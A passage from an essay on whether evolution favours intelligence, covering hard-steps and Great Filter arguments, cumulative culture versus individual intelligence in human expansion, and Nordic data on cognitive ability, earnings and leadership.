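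- A group that starts well away from the minimum spreads evenly in both directions if the trend is passive. If it is driven, the group's spread tends to be lopsided, like that of life as a whole.

The first test favours Gould, since bacteria are still everywhere. But it says little about animals that already have brains, which could have a driven trend of their own. For them the second test is more useful, and it gives a split result. Chris Venditti and colleagues reported in 2024 that relative brain size has tended to increase over time in only three orders of mammals: primates, rodents and carnivores. The trend was by far the strongest in primates. So there has been a push towards larger brains in some groups, including our own, but not in mammals generally. (A passive trend overall doesn't mean that selection was absent. It may have favoured larger brains in some places and smaller ones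 in others, as it did on the islands where *Myotragus* lived.)

Gould also believed that if life's history ran again, the chance of anything like human intelligence would be "vanishingly small". This doesn't follow from the trend being passive. In the example, random change reliably takes some lineage past 20 units in 100 steps, though which one is unpredictable. Whether random change would produce human-level intelligence depends on how far away that level is, how many lineages there are, and how long they have. According to Sagan, Gould still signed a 1982 petition supporting the search for extraterrestrial intelligence.

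### Hard steps and the timing of human origins

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter tried to get round the selection effect by asking *when* humans appeared. Earth is about 4.6 billion years old and will probably become uninhabitable in about another billion years, as the Sun brightens. Carter saw no reason for the time evolution needs to produce intelligence to be close to the time a planet stays habitable, since the two depend on different processes. The time evolution needs would probably be either much shorter or much longer. If it were much shorter, we should find ourselves on a young Earth. Carter concluded that it is much longer, so most planets with life become uninhabitable before intelligence evolves. On the few where it does evolve, it often appears late.

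Carter proposed that a few "hard steps" cause the delay. A hard step is one that evolution has to pass on the way to intelligence but is unlikely to pass in the time available, or "against the odds within the allowed time", as *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) puts it. If a planet needs *n* hard steps in sequence, its chance of having finished by time *t* is proportional to *t*^*n*. Among the few planets that finish within their habitable lifetime *T*, the average finishing time is therefore:

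*nT*/(*n* + 1)

On planets where intelligence evolves, it appears on average halfway through the planet's habitable lifetime if one hard step is needed, and 80 per cent of the way through if four are needed. Humans appeared at about the 80 per cent point on Earth. Carter originally assumed that Earth would stay habitable for 10 billion years, which suggested only one or two steps. This timing gives only a loose estimate of the number of steps, because even with one hard step, intelligence would take at least 80 per cent of the available time on a fifth of the planets where it evolves.

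We can infer almost nothing about how difficult a hard step was from how long it took. Robin Hanson explained this with locks. Suppose someone has an hour to open several locks by trial and error, and we hear only about the people who succeed. Shulman and Bostrom point out that even if one of five locks would normally take a million years to open, successful people would open it in 12 to 18 minutes on average, about the same time as they would take to open a lock that normally takes ten hours. Similarly, the fact that humans evolved from an ape-like ancestor in about 6 million years doesn't show that it was easy. It does suggest that at most one hard step occurred in that period, because two would be unlikely to fall so close together.

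Snyder-Beattie and colleagues turned the argument into probabilities for four steps: the origins of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence. They first assumed that each step could take anywhere from a few minutes to 10 billion billion years on average. On that assumption alone, there was an 18 per cent probability that a planet like Earth has at least a 1 per cent chance of completing all four. When they added the dates from Earth's record, that probability fell to 0.03 per cent.

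Much of this depends on the starting assumptions. The dates are strong evidence against very fast steps, but they fit a step that takes 100 billion years about as well as one that takes a trillion. If no step could take more than about 60 billion years on average, the 0.03 per cent would rise to 10 per cent. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think such a cap would be unreasonable given how little anyone knows. They agree that a second, independent origin of any step would show that that step was not extremely unlikely.

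They also answer Sagan's argument that there are many routes to intelligence. If there were a much easier route that avoided these steps, most intelligent species would have taken it, and we should expect to find it in our own history.

### The 2025 reassessment

Carter could not think of a reason why evolution would have been held up, but Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) argue in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* that Earth scientists easily can. Earth was unfit for humans for most of its history. People need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and the air has reliably held that much for only about the last 400 million years, or 9 per cent of Earth's history. Open fires need about 88 per cent of today's oxygen level. If complex cells and animals also had to wait for suitable conditions, there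 may have been no hard steps at all.

Researchers usually identify hard steps by looking for developments that evolved only once. Mills and colleagues give two other reasons why a development might appear unique. First, other examples may have died out without leaving a trace. The ancestors of plants acquired photosynthesis by absorbing a bacterium over a billion years ago, and biologists long thought this had happened only once. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something very similar around 100 million years ago. Only three such species are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years earlier, we would not know about them. Second, the first lineage to make a breakthrough may stop others from repeating it.

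Mills and colleagues don't claim to have disproved the hard-steps model. Watson defends a version of it that includes slow changes to the planet. If evolution had to wait a total of 1.5 billion years for such changes, the best estimate of the number of hard steps falls from four to two or three. Watson still counts the origin of humans as a hard step, because a technological species could apparently have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years.

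Oxygen can explain why humans did not appear a billion years ago, but not why they took 400 million years to appear once the air was suitable. If intelligence typically took 50 million years to evolve after that point, the chance of waiting 400 million years would be about 1 in 3,000. But the wait doesn't show that the last step was hard. If suitable conditions last another billion years, humans appeared less than a third of the way through the period in which they could have. That timing fits one unlikely step, but also a long series of easy ones, such as legs, warm blood and larger brains, each of which took time.

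Astronomers may be able to test part of this. If there are no hard steps, many Earth-like planets that are old enough should have oxygen-rich air, but almost none should if oxygen-producing photosynthesis was a hard step. Even finding many oxygen-rich planets would not show how often animals on them become intelligent.

### The Great Filter

In 1998 Hanson applied similar reasoning to the apparent absence of aliens. He listed nine steps from a suitable planet to a civilisation that spreads across the galaxy. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) describes one of them as the appearance of intelligent animals that use tools. Since no civilisation seems to have spread this far, Hanson argued that at least one step must be very unlikely, and he called this obstacle the Great Filter.

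If the Great Filter comes before intelligence, Mayr was right that intelligence is rare. If it comes afterwards, intelligence may be common but usually destroys itself or stays on its home planet, which would fit Klotz's warning better. The case Mills and colleagues make against hard steps undermines only the early part of the filter, though they suggest it undermines the whole idea. If evolution reaches intelligence easily, the lack of evidence for other civilisations becomes harder to explain, and a filter ahead of us becomes more likely. That lack may not need much explaining, though, since astronomers have searched only a tiny part of the galaxy for signals.

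### Whether the first intelligent species blocks a second

Mayr took the lack of a second civilised species as a sign that intelligence is not favoured or is very hard to reach. It could instead mean that intelligence works so well that the first species to have it prevents a second civilised species from emerging. Sagan made a similar point about human societies. Only one civilisation developed radio, but the Aztecs might eventually have done so if Europeans had not destroyed their civilisation. Mills and colleagues call this "pulling up the ladder", and suggest that human-like intelligence may have evolved several times among our relatives before *Homo sapiens* drove the others to extinction. Researchers still disagree about whether humans caused the Neanderthals' extinction.

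Even if they did, Neanderthals and modern humans inherited large brains from the same ancestors, whereas octopuses evolved their intelligence separately. Neanderthals therefore show that one lineage could split into several intelligent species, but not that other lineages could have evolved such intelligence too.

Blocking also can't explain why no intelligent species seems to have appeared in the 400 million years before humans, who have existed for only about 300,000 years. The lack of a second one since then is less puzzling. If a new intelligent species arose every 10 million years on average, there would be only a 3 per cent chance of one appearing in 300,000 years, even without blocking.

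If an earlier intelligent species had taken over the planet, humans might never have evolved, so this selection effect made it likely that we would find ourselves without predecessors. But if intelligence evolved easily and the first intelligent species usually blocked the rest, most observers would belong to species that arose soon after conditions allowed it, and humans don't seem to belong to one. Humans now control so much of the land that we may well block any other animal from evolving high intelligence after us, but such blocking is not a good reason to think that intelligence evolves easily.

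### What one planet can show about steady growth

If intelligence tended to grow wherever animals compete, most lineages with brains should have become steadily cleverer. Land animals have had hundreds of millions of years to do so, but most have not, and some have lost brain tissue. This is good evidence against steady growth as a general rule. The selection effect doesn't weaken it, because observers could also have evolved on a planet where every lineage was getting cleverer.

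It is much harder to rule out growth in intelligence that sustains itself only above some threshold. Perhaps an animal has to be clever enough to cook, or to teach its young complicated skills, before the benefits of further gains outweigh the drawbacks. If such a threshold exists, only one lineage is known to have passed it, so nobody can say how often animals reach it or what usually happens next.

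Brains did not keep growing in that one lineage either. Human ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size in about three million years, but the earliest members of our own species, 300,000 years ago, already had brains about as large as ours. A limit such as the size of the birth canal or the energy a brain needs may have stopped the growth. Yet people later farmed, built cities and travelled to the Moon without any further increase in brain size.

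## Human expansion and the part played by culture

People spread across most of the world with brains no larger than those of the first *Homo sapiens*. One group left Africa between 50,000 and 60,000 years ago. Its descendants reached Australia by about 45,000 years ago, the Arctic Ocean by 30,000 and the far south of South America by 13,000. By 5,000 years ago, people lived in almost every kind of land habitat outside Antarctica, a wider range than any other land vertebrate.

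Researchers disagree about whether general intelligence explains human expansion. Pinker, in *The cognitive niche* (2010), argues that it does, together with language and cooperation. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, in *The cultural niche* (2011), accept that humans are probably smarter than chimpanzees, but say that nobody is smart enough to work out alone how to live in even one of the habitats humans occupy. They think cumulative culture, the know-how inherited from earlier generations, matters more.

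### Outwitting other species

John Tooby and Irven DeVore proposed the idea of a cognitive niche in 1987. Apart from fruit, almost everything an animal eats is part of another organism, which has evolved speed, armour or poison to protect itself. Predators evolve better ways of attacking and prey evolve better defences, so neither usually gets far ahead. Humans can get far ahead because a hunter can invent a trap in an afternoon, while the prey may need hundreds of generations to evolve a defence against it.

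Pinker thinks that reasoning, language and cooperation evolved together because each made the others more useful. Someone who teaches another person to fish keeps the skill, so language lets people help others at little loss to themselves, and those they help may return the favour later. Pinker's example is how the Yanomamö of the Amazon hunt armadillos. They find an occupied burrow by the insects at its entrance, smoke it, and seal the other exits where smoke comes out. On one hunt, after the hunters had dug several holes and missed the animal, a man pushed a knotted vine down the burrow and twirled it so that the others could hear where to dig. The smoking technique had been handed down, but the man seems to have thought of the vine on the spot.

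Large brains use energy and make childbirth more dangerous, so their benefits have to outweigh these disadvantages. Pinker suggests that they did in human ancestors because those ancestors already had free hands, ate some meat and lived in groups. On this account, it is "superfluous" to give cultural evolution a primary role in explaining how the human mind evolved. How the mind evolved is a slightly different question from why humans spread so widely, and Pinker's account and the cultural one conflict less than their proponents suggest.

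### Explorers who starved where others lived well

Winter temperatures on King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic, average between −25 and −35 °C. The Netsilik Inuit have lived there for almost a thousand years. They wore layered caribou skins, sewn with sinew through holes narrower than the thread. They heated snow houses with lamps that burned seal fat, and hunted seals by waiting motionless over breathing holes in the ice. They had only driftwood, horn and antler for making bows, so they strengthened them with a web of sinew.

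Sir John Franklin's expedition became trapped in the ice near King William Island in 1846 with two well-equipped ships and a large library. When food ran short, the men tried to walk out, and all of them died. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island from 1903, learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and drive dog sleds, and came home safely. Boyd and colleagues conclude that Franklin's men were as intelligent as the Inuit and had two years to use that intelligence, but lacked the local knowledge.

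The comparison is not quite fair, because Amundsen's party had seven men, while more than a hundred of Franklin's men left the ships, many of them already ill. The Netsilik lived in that area in small groups that kept moving, and even expert hunters might have struggled to feed so many people. A closer match is the Burke and Wills expedition, which left three men stranded at Cooper Creek in Australia in 1861. They ate a local fern called nardoo, probably without preparing it properly. Burke and Wills died, but John King lived with the Yandruwandha people until a rescue party came.

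The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland provide better evidence, because they already knew how to live in the Arctic. An epidemic in the 1820s killed many of the older people, and the survivors buried the dead with their possessions, as custom required. Afterwards the group had no kayaks, bows or fishing spears. They remembered that these tools had existed but could not recreate them, even though caribou and fish were plentiful and the group was shrinking. Around 1862, Inuit from Baffin Island arrived with the missing tools. The Polar Inuit adopted the tools at once, and their population grew.

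Intelligence still matters, because people had to develop the tools. Boyd and colleagues describe how Greenlanders learned to shoot from kayaks, which tended to veer off course while the hunter took aim. In 1824 a respected hunter named Jens Reimer tried trailing a line behind the boat, then fastened a wooden plate to the stern to imitate a European rudder. Neither worked well. Younger hunters made poor copies of the plate and hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment, which happened to steady the kayak. Fifty years of small changes produced the modern keel, in a process that combined some reasoning and imitation with a good deal of luck.

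### Why copying alone does not help

Learning from others saves the effort of working things out, but that saving alone does not make a population better off. The anthropologist Alan Rogers showed why in 1988. Suppose the right behaviour is worth 10 units, and working it out uses up 3, which leaves 7. An imitator copies a random member of the previous generation with no such effort, but in one generation out of ten conditions change and the old behaviour becomes worthless. While imitators are rare, they copy people who worked out the behaviour themselves and average 9, so imitation spreads. As it spreads, imitators increasingly copy other imitators, whose information may date from before the last change. By the time imitators make up 74 per cent of the population, their average has fallen to 7, and everyone does only as well as if nobody could imitate.

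Culture can raise average fitness only if it improves information as well as passing it on. Boyd and colleagues suggest three ways it can do this. People can rely on their own judgement when the evidence is clear and copy others when it isn't. They can start from an inherited design and improve it slightly. They can also copy whoever is most successful, which spreads good designs even if nobody knows why they work.

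A small change to the example shows how much the first of these matters. In 2007 Magnus Enquist and colleagues analysed learners who copy first and work things out for themselves only if copying fails. If everyone does this, copying fails in one generation out of ten, and the average rises to 10 − 0.3 = 9.7 (assuming that failed copying carries no penalty and is easy to notice). This strategy does better than thinking alone or copying alone, but it requires the ability to do both.

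When failure is hard to notice, a clever person may do worse than an obedient one. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide, which people remove by lengthy soaking and toasting. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* (2020) points out that amounts too small to taste can still do serious harm over time. Someone who tried skipping a step would save work and notice nothing wrong while slowly being poisoned. In Fiji, taboos stop pregnant women from eating fish that are likely to contain toxins, yet the women give quite different explanations for following them.

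Children seem well suited to learning this kind of practice. When an adult opens a puzzle box using some unnecessary steps, children copy every step, while chimpanzees mostly skip the unnecessary ones. The chimpanzees are more efficient in the experiment, but a child who copies everything will also learn the whole manioc recipe, along with any harmful customs that are common.

People can even improve a design without understanding it. In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues asked chains of five students to adjust the weights on a wheel to make it roll down a track faster. Each student saw the previous one's last attempts. The wheels got faster along the chain, but later students were no better than earlier ones at predicting which of two wheels would roll faster.

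### Toddlers against chimpanzees and orangutans

If humans are simply more intelligent than other apes, they should do better on every kind of mental test. If they have evolved mainly to learn from each other, young children should be ahead on social tests before they are ahead on others. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested this on 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Each took the same 16 tasks over several days. These are the average shares of correct answers:

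| Tests | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical: space, quantities and causes | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Social: learning from a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Social: communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Social: reading others' goals and attention | 65% | 40% | 36% |

The children matched the chimpanzees on the physical tests and beat them easily on the social ones. A toddler's brain is more than twice the size of an adult chimpanzee's, so if a bigger brain improved all thinking equally, we would expect the children to have done better on the physical tests too.

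Much of the social gap comes from one task of only three trials, in which an adult showed how to solve a problem and the subject then tried it. The children led the chimpanzees by 38 percentage points across all the social tests, but would have led by about 20 without this task. The demonstrator was also always human, which may have favoured the children. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies using these social tasks found no sign that apes did better with a partner of their own species.

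Children and chimpanzees tied on the physical tests overall, but they differed on individual tasks. Chimpanzees were much better at using a stick to reach a reward (74 per cent against 23). Children were better at all three tasks that required them to work out a cause before acting, such as using noise to tell which cup held a reward. Herrmann and colleagues concede that the distinctive human skill may therefore be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

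The physical tests may also miss real differences in ability. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave the same tests to 18 macaques and baboons and found results largely comparable to those of the apes, whose brains are much larger. Either apes are no better than monkeys at physical reasoning, or the tests are too blunt to show the difference. In the second case, the tie between toddlers and chimpanzees is weak evidence that they reason equally well. The children were also only two years old, while the chimpanzees averaged ten. Human adults are far better than chimpanzees at physical reasoning, and the comparison with toddlers cannot show how much of that advantage comes from learning from others and how much from the brain maturing.

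Social learning and individual intelligence may not be separate. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, compared two species living in similar conditions in zoos. Sumatran orangutans, which are more sociable in the wild, were better at solving problems by themselves than the more solitary Bornean orangutans. This fits the idea that when a species has more to learn from others, selection also improves its ability to learn alone.

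### Do larger populations have better tools?

If culture does most of the work, a population's size might matter more than the brainpower of its members. Joseph Henrich proposed a model of this in 2004. Everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most fall short, but a few gifted or lucky learners do better than the person they copied, and a large population contains more of them. The change in average skill per generation is:

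Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Here *N* is the number of people who can learn from one another, α is how far a typical learner falls short, and β is how much learners vary. If α is 5 times β, skill grows only in populations above about 83 people. If α is 7 times β, the threshold is about 616. A skill that is 40 per cent harder to copy therefore needs more than seven times as many people to sustain it. A population that shrinks below the threshold gradually loses the skill, even though nobody has become less intelligent.

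Henrich applied the model to Tasmania. People had lived there for tens of thousands of years when rising seas cut it off from mainland Australia about 12,000 years ago, and its toolkit was unusually simple when Europeans arrived. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues object in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016) that bone points are the only kind of artefact Tasmanians are known to have given up, and that these were easy to make by breaking a bone and rubbing it on something rough. Tasmanians stopped making them about 4,000 years ago but went on to make seaworthy bark canoes, woven baskets and waterproof shelters, which are all harder to make. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016) that little depended on Tasmania, although it was the model's original example, and left it for a separate paper.

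Other evidence is more favourable. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared fishing tools on ten Pacific island groups around the time of European contact. Hawaii, with 275,000 people, had 71 kinds of tool, while Malekula, with about 1,100, had 13. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013) found that population size accounted for 27 per cent of the variation in the number of tools, and 39 per cent in the number of parts, across 40 farming and herding groups. The risk of running out of food did not explain the differences.

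Among hunter-gatherers, by contrast, the risk of shortages usually predicts toolkits and population size usually doesn't, perhaps because people who often face shortages need more specialised equipment. Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that tested population size against at least one rival explanation, and only two supported it.

Henrich and colleagues reply that several of the six negative results reuse the same data and that one of the studies contains no test. They also say that the negative studies measure population incorrectly. The model depends on how many people share knowledge, but one dataset treats nine Shoshone groups as separate populations even though they intermarried and held rituals together. This is a good objection, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* (2022) shows that the relevant number also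 depends on how people learn, and can be much lower than a headcount if many people copy the same few experts. Until someone measures that number directly, supporters can explain away most negative results.

Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because researchers decide who can learn from whom. In most of them, larger groups kept or developed better techniques. An exception is *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), in which people made paper planes after seeing one, two or four earlier designs. The planes improved over the generations only when people saw a single design, and even then they improved no faster than when individuals practised alone. People who saw more designs may have had too much to remember.

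The dispute over group size does not undermine the main cultural argument. Small groups could have kept complex knowledge and still depended on it to survive.

### Long periods without dominance

For most of their history, humans were not especially dominant, and 100,000 years ago there was little reason to consider *Homo sapiens* a success. Genetic evidence suggests that for a long time our ancestors included only tens of thousands of breeding adults, and probably no more than several million people were alive when farming began about 12,000 years ago. Chimpanzees and orangutans are more genetically varied than humans, which suggests that their populations were once larger than ours.

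Several early expansions failed. Modern humans were living in what is now Israel about 100,000 years ago, but then seem to have disappeared from the area for a long time. In 2024 Arev Sümer and colleagues reported genomes from people who lived in Germany and Czechia around 45,000 years ago and whose group has no known living descendants.

Neanderthals had brains as large as ours and lived in Europe and western Asia for more than 300,000 years. They hunted large animals, used fire and made glue from birch bark, so they had culture as well as intelligence. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago. Modern humans partly absorbed them, since people outside Africa still carry around 2 per cent Neanderthal DNA.

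Neanderthals could have disappeared even if modern humans were no more intelligent and no better at learning from each other. Oren Kolodny and Marcus Feldman showed this in 2017 with a model in which the two species are equally capable, and small groups of each die out at random and are replaced by neighbours. Modern humans keep arriving from Africa, while no Neanderthals arrive from anywhere else, so the Neanderthals eventually disappear. The model doesn't prove that this happened, but it does mean that the Neanderthals' disappearance is weak evidence of any difference in ability.

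Species with smaller brains also lasted a long time. *Homo erectus*, whose brain was about two-thirds the size of ours, lasted for well over a million years, several times as long as our species has so far. *Homo naledi*, with a brain less than half the size of ours, lived in southern Africa between about 335,000 and 236,000 years ago, when larger-brained relatives already existed. *Homo floresiensis* survived on Flores until roughly 50,000 years ago, around the time modern humans reached that part of the world. The timing is consistent with modern humans displacing it, but the dates are too rough to rule out other causes.

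### Whether human brains have shrunk

Modern human brains may have shrunk while human power grew. Many skulls from the last Ice Age seem to have held brains about a tenth larger than those of people today. In 2021 Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues analysed 985 fossil and modern skulls and concluded that brains had shrunk rapidly, starting about 3,000 years ago. They suggested that people in complex societies could rely on what others knew, and so needed less brain tissue.

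Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalysed the data in 2022 and found no such decline. More than half the skulls came from the last hundred years, and few came from around the time of the supposed change, so the estimated date depended heavily on a handful of specimens. DeSilva's team defended its conclusion the following year. Others accept a decline but place it earlier and link it to a warmer climate or smaller bodies.

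Even if brain volume did fall by a tenth, people might not have become much less intelligent. In 2015 Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined many studies and found a correlation of only 0.24 between brain volume and IQ scores. A tenth is about one standard deviation of brain volume, so if the link were entirely causal, people would have lost about 3.6 IQ points.

### How selection could produce a capacity for new problems

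Natural selection works on problems that recur over many generations, so it is hard to see how evolution could have produced an ability to solve new ones. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby called this "the enigma of human intelligence". Tooby answered "To heck if I know!" when the psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman asked him in 2006 what to make of general intelligence, according to Scientific American's *Is General Intelligence Compatible with Evolutionary Psychology?*

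The psychologist Satoshi Kanazawa proposed that general intelligence evolved specifically to deal with novelty, because new problems arose often enough in ancestral life to matter, even though no single problem recurred. Dan Chiappe and Kevin MacDonald also see it as an adaptation to novelty, but a broader one. Koenigshofer (2017), in *General Intelligence*, objects that both proposals are self-contradictory, because problems that occurred often enough for selection to act on them must have had something in common, which neither theory identifies.

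Koenigshofer answers that the details of problems change but the relations within them recur. The berry that makes a forager ill may be unfamiliar, but effects have always followed causes, things that look similar have often behaved alike, and events that occurred together once have tended to do so again. Natural selection could therefore build in a sensitivity to causes, similarities and correlations, which people could then use to reason about berries, traps and eventually electrons.

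Kanazawa's theory also predicts that general intelligence should help with unfamiliar problems but not with ones that our ancestors often faced. Kaufman and colleagues tested this with a puzzle in which four cards show, say, A, D, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with an A on one side has a 3 on the other. Only 10 to 20 per cent of people correctly answer that you must turn over A and 7 to check the rule. But over 75 per cent succeed when a puzzle with the same logic is about a familiar social situation, which Cosmides and Tooby take as evidence of a dedicated mechanism for catching cheats. Kaufman's team gave people 70 such problems, and Scientific American reports that those with higher general intelligence were more accurate on all types, including the ones about cheating and physical danger. So general intelligence helps even with problems that dedicated mechanisms may make easier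 for everyone.

Pinker argues that people reuse old abilities for new subjects. For example, they say a meeting "went from 3:00 to 4:00" as if it had moved through space, and similar analogies let them apply reasoning about objects and forces to mathematics or law.

The puzzle seems less deep when we consider the immune system, which can make antibodies against molecules that no ancestor ever met because the arrival of new germs was itself a recurring problem. Social learning solves the puzzle in a similar way. Some members of a group will cope with any given problem better than others, so copying whoever is doing well is a useful rule even when nobody has seen the problem before.

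### The strategy that spread

Intelligence and inherited knowledge complement each other. Franklin's men had plenty of intelligence but the wrong knowledge for the Arctic. Chimpanzees have useful traditions but hardly build on them. Neither intelligence nor culture alone would have taken humans far. The people who spread were clever enough to judge and improve what they learned, and willing to copy much that they didn't understand.

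Cooperation also contributed to human expansion, since knowledge spreads only as far as people are willing to share it. *The origins of human cumulative culture* (Migliano and Vinicius, 2022) traces human culture to the way hunter-gatherers live, with unrelated families sharing camps and moving often between them. In 2014, Kim Hill and colleagues estimated that a man in either of two hunter-gatherer societies might interact with about 1,000 people over a lifetime, while a male chimpanzee interacts with only about 20 other males.

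Knowledge and population size account for most of the growth in human power over the last 60,000 years, because they changed enormously while brains did not. These two factors also decided contests between equally intelligent people. Farmers from what is now Turkey began spreading into Europe about 8,500 years ago, and ancient DNA shows that they largely replaced the hunter-gatherers in many regions. Nothing suggests that the farmers were more intelligent. Their skeletons are often shorter than those of the hunter-gatherers and show more signs of disease, but farming fed more people from the same land.

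## Cognitive ability, income and political power

Comparing early farmers with hunter-gatherers cannot isolate the effect of intelligence, because the two groups lived so differently. The effect should be easier to see within one modern country, where people live under the same laws and can use much the same technology. The best data come from Nordic armies, which tested almost every young man for decades. Researchers have matched the scores with tax records to compare men's ability at about 18 with their pay at about 40.

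### Test scores and later earnings

People with higher test scores tend to earn more, but the link is weak. In 2007 the sociologist Tarmo Strenze combined many long-running studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between intelligence and income, which means that differences in intelligence accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in income. The true link is probably stronger, because income in any one year also reflects chance events such as illness and job changes.

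Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, reduced this problem by following Swedish men's pay for several years. They used 59,387 men with 11 years of records centred on the age of 40, according to the sample description that Wash Park Prophet (2023) quotes. Ability and pay rose together across most of the range, but above about €60,000 a year average ability levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, an IQ of about 115. The best-paid 1 per cent scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay.

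The plateau did not appear in Finland. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, studied 336,000 Finnish men over the same ages. The relation between ability and earnings looked almost identical in the two countries up to the 90th percentile of earnings, but above that point Finnish ability scores rose faster than they did below it. On average, men at the 80th percentile of earnings were at the 60th percentile of ability, those at the 90th were at the 68th, and those in the top 1 per cent were at the 80th.

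Terviö then worked with Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg to add Norway, using more than 350,000 men from each country. According to Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), they found the same steep rise in Norway. The top 1 per cent of earners scored one standard deviation higher than men with median earnings. Some men with high scores earned very little, but almost no men with very low scores reached the top.

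Nobody has explained why Sweden differs. Terviö suggests that Sweden and Finland may draw the line between wages and investment income differently, which would matter most for the rich. The Swedish study counted only wages, and *The Different Returns to Cognitive Ability in the Labor and Capital Markets* (Bastani, Karlsson and Waldenström, 2023) found that cognitive ability predicts Swedes' capital income much better than their labour earnings. However, leaving business income out of the Finnish figures made little difference. Future top earners in Sweden may also have taken the test less seriously, though it is hard to see why Finns would not have done the same. Far larger samples from two other countries show no plateau, so it is probably peculiar to the Swedish data or to Swedish wages.

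The studies differ on how intelligence changes with pay among the highest earners, but in all three countries the best-paid men are only about one standard deviation more intelligent than ordinary earners.

### Chief executives and politicians

*Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) uses Swedish army records on 1.3 million men, about 26,000 of whom ran companies between 2004 and 2010. The army gave each recruit a cognitive test and had a psychologist interview him and rate qualities such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. The paper calls this rating noncognitive ability.

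The median chief executive of a company with assets of at least 10 billion kronor (about $1.3 billion) had scored higher than 83 per cent of men on the cognitive test and 92 per cent on the interview, and was taller than 74 per cent. When the researchers combined the three traits, weighting each by how well it predicted becoming a chief executive, he scored higher than 95 per cent of men. By those weights, an extra centimetre of height counted as much as about 0.9 IQ points.

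But more than 60,000 men had a better combination of traits than this median chief executive. Many had chosen medicine or engineering, but more than 100 such men worked in lower management jobs for every large-company chief executive. Large-company chief executives earned about 12 times as much as the general population, and still 9.7 times as much after adjusting for the three traits. Adams and colleagues suggest that experience, connections and luck may explain much of the remaining gap.

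Among the chief executives, pay rose with cognitive ability in a nearly straight line, even within the top 4 per cent of scores, with no sign of a level above which extra intelligence stopped helping or became a handicap. But the three traits together explained only about 9 per cent of the variation in their pay.

Pay can also change without a change in talent. *Since You’re So Rich, You Must Be Really Smart* (Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg, 2018) found that pay in Swedish finance rose sharply without any rise in the measured talent of its workers.

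Politicians look much like business leaders. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, use these figures for Swedish men, which Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues compiled from the same army tests:

| Occupation | Average score (standard deviations above the mean) | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
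| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Chief executives (250 or more employees) | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives (10–24 employees) | 0.4 | 675 |

The people who run large companies and the country are clearly more intelligent than average, but less intelligent than doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if leadership depended mainly on the kind of thinking IQ tests measure, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent, about three standard deviations above the mean. Since they don't, Barak and Edelman infer that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns in these jobs.

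### Testing the inference with four traits

That inference does not follow, because leaders would have moderate scores even if intelligence always helped. Suppose success is the sum of four independent traits, say intelligence, charm, ambition and luck. Each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and all four count equally:

S = I + C + A + L

The standard deviation of S is √4 = 2, so each trait has a correlation of 1/2 = 0.5 with success. About 1 person in 32,000 is 4 standard deviations above average in success. These people's traits add up to 8, so they average 2 standard deviations above the mean in each. Only about 1 in 100 of them is at least 4 standard deviations above average in intelligence. Yet in this model, an extra unit of intelligence adds as much to success at the top as at the bottom.

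Someone of average intelligence has about a 1 in 500,000 chance of being at least 4 standard deviations above average in success. For someone 4 standard deviations above average in intelligence, the chance is about 1 in 100, which is about 5,000 times as high. But such people are so rare that they hardly affect the average intelligence of the most successful people.

The Swedish chief executives fit this pattern. The median large-company chief executive earned more than 99.9 per cent of the population, equivalent to about 3.1 standard deviations above the mean in a normal distribution. If ability and income had a correlation of 0.3, we would expect a cognitive score 0.3 × 3.1 = 0.93 standard deviations above the mean. The actual score was in the top 17 per cent, or about 0.95 standard deviations above the mean. Only 17 per cent of these executives came from the top 4 per cent of scorers,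 but a man in that top 4 per cent was still about five times as likely as other men to run a large company.

The Finnish earnings data also fit a straight line. If the correlation between ability and earnings were 0.4 throughout, men at the 80th percentile of earnings would be at about the 60th percentile of ability, those at the 90th at about the 65th, and those in the top 1 per cent at about the 78th. Terviö found the 60th, 68th and 80th. The curve gets steeper near the top mainly because the top percentiles are further apart in standard deviations, so the steepening isn't evidence that returns to intelligence accelerate.

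Even a real plateau like the Swedish one would not show that intelligence had stopped helping. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes models by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu in which each success makes the next more likely. Because moderately skilled people are much more common than brilliant ones, the moderately skilled who get lucky early fill most of the top places.

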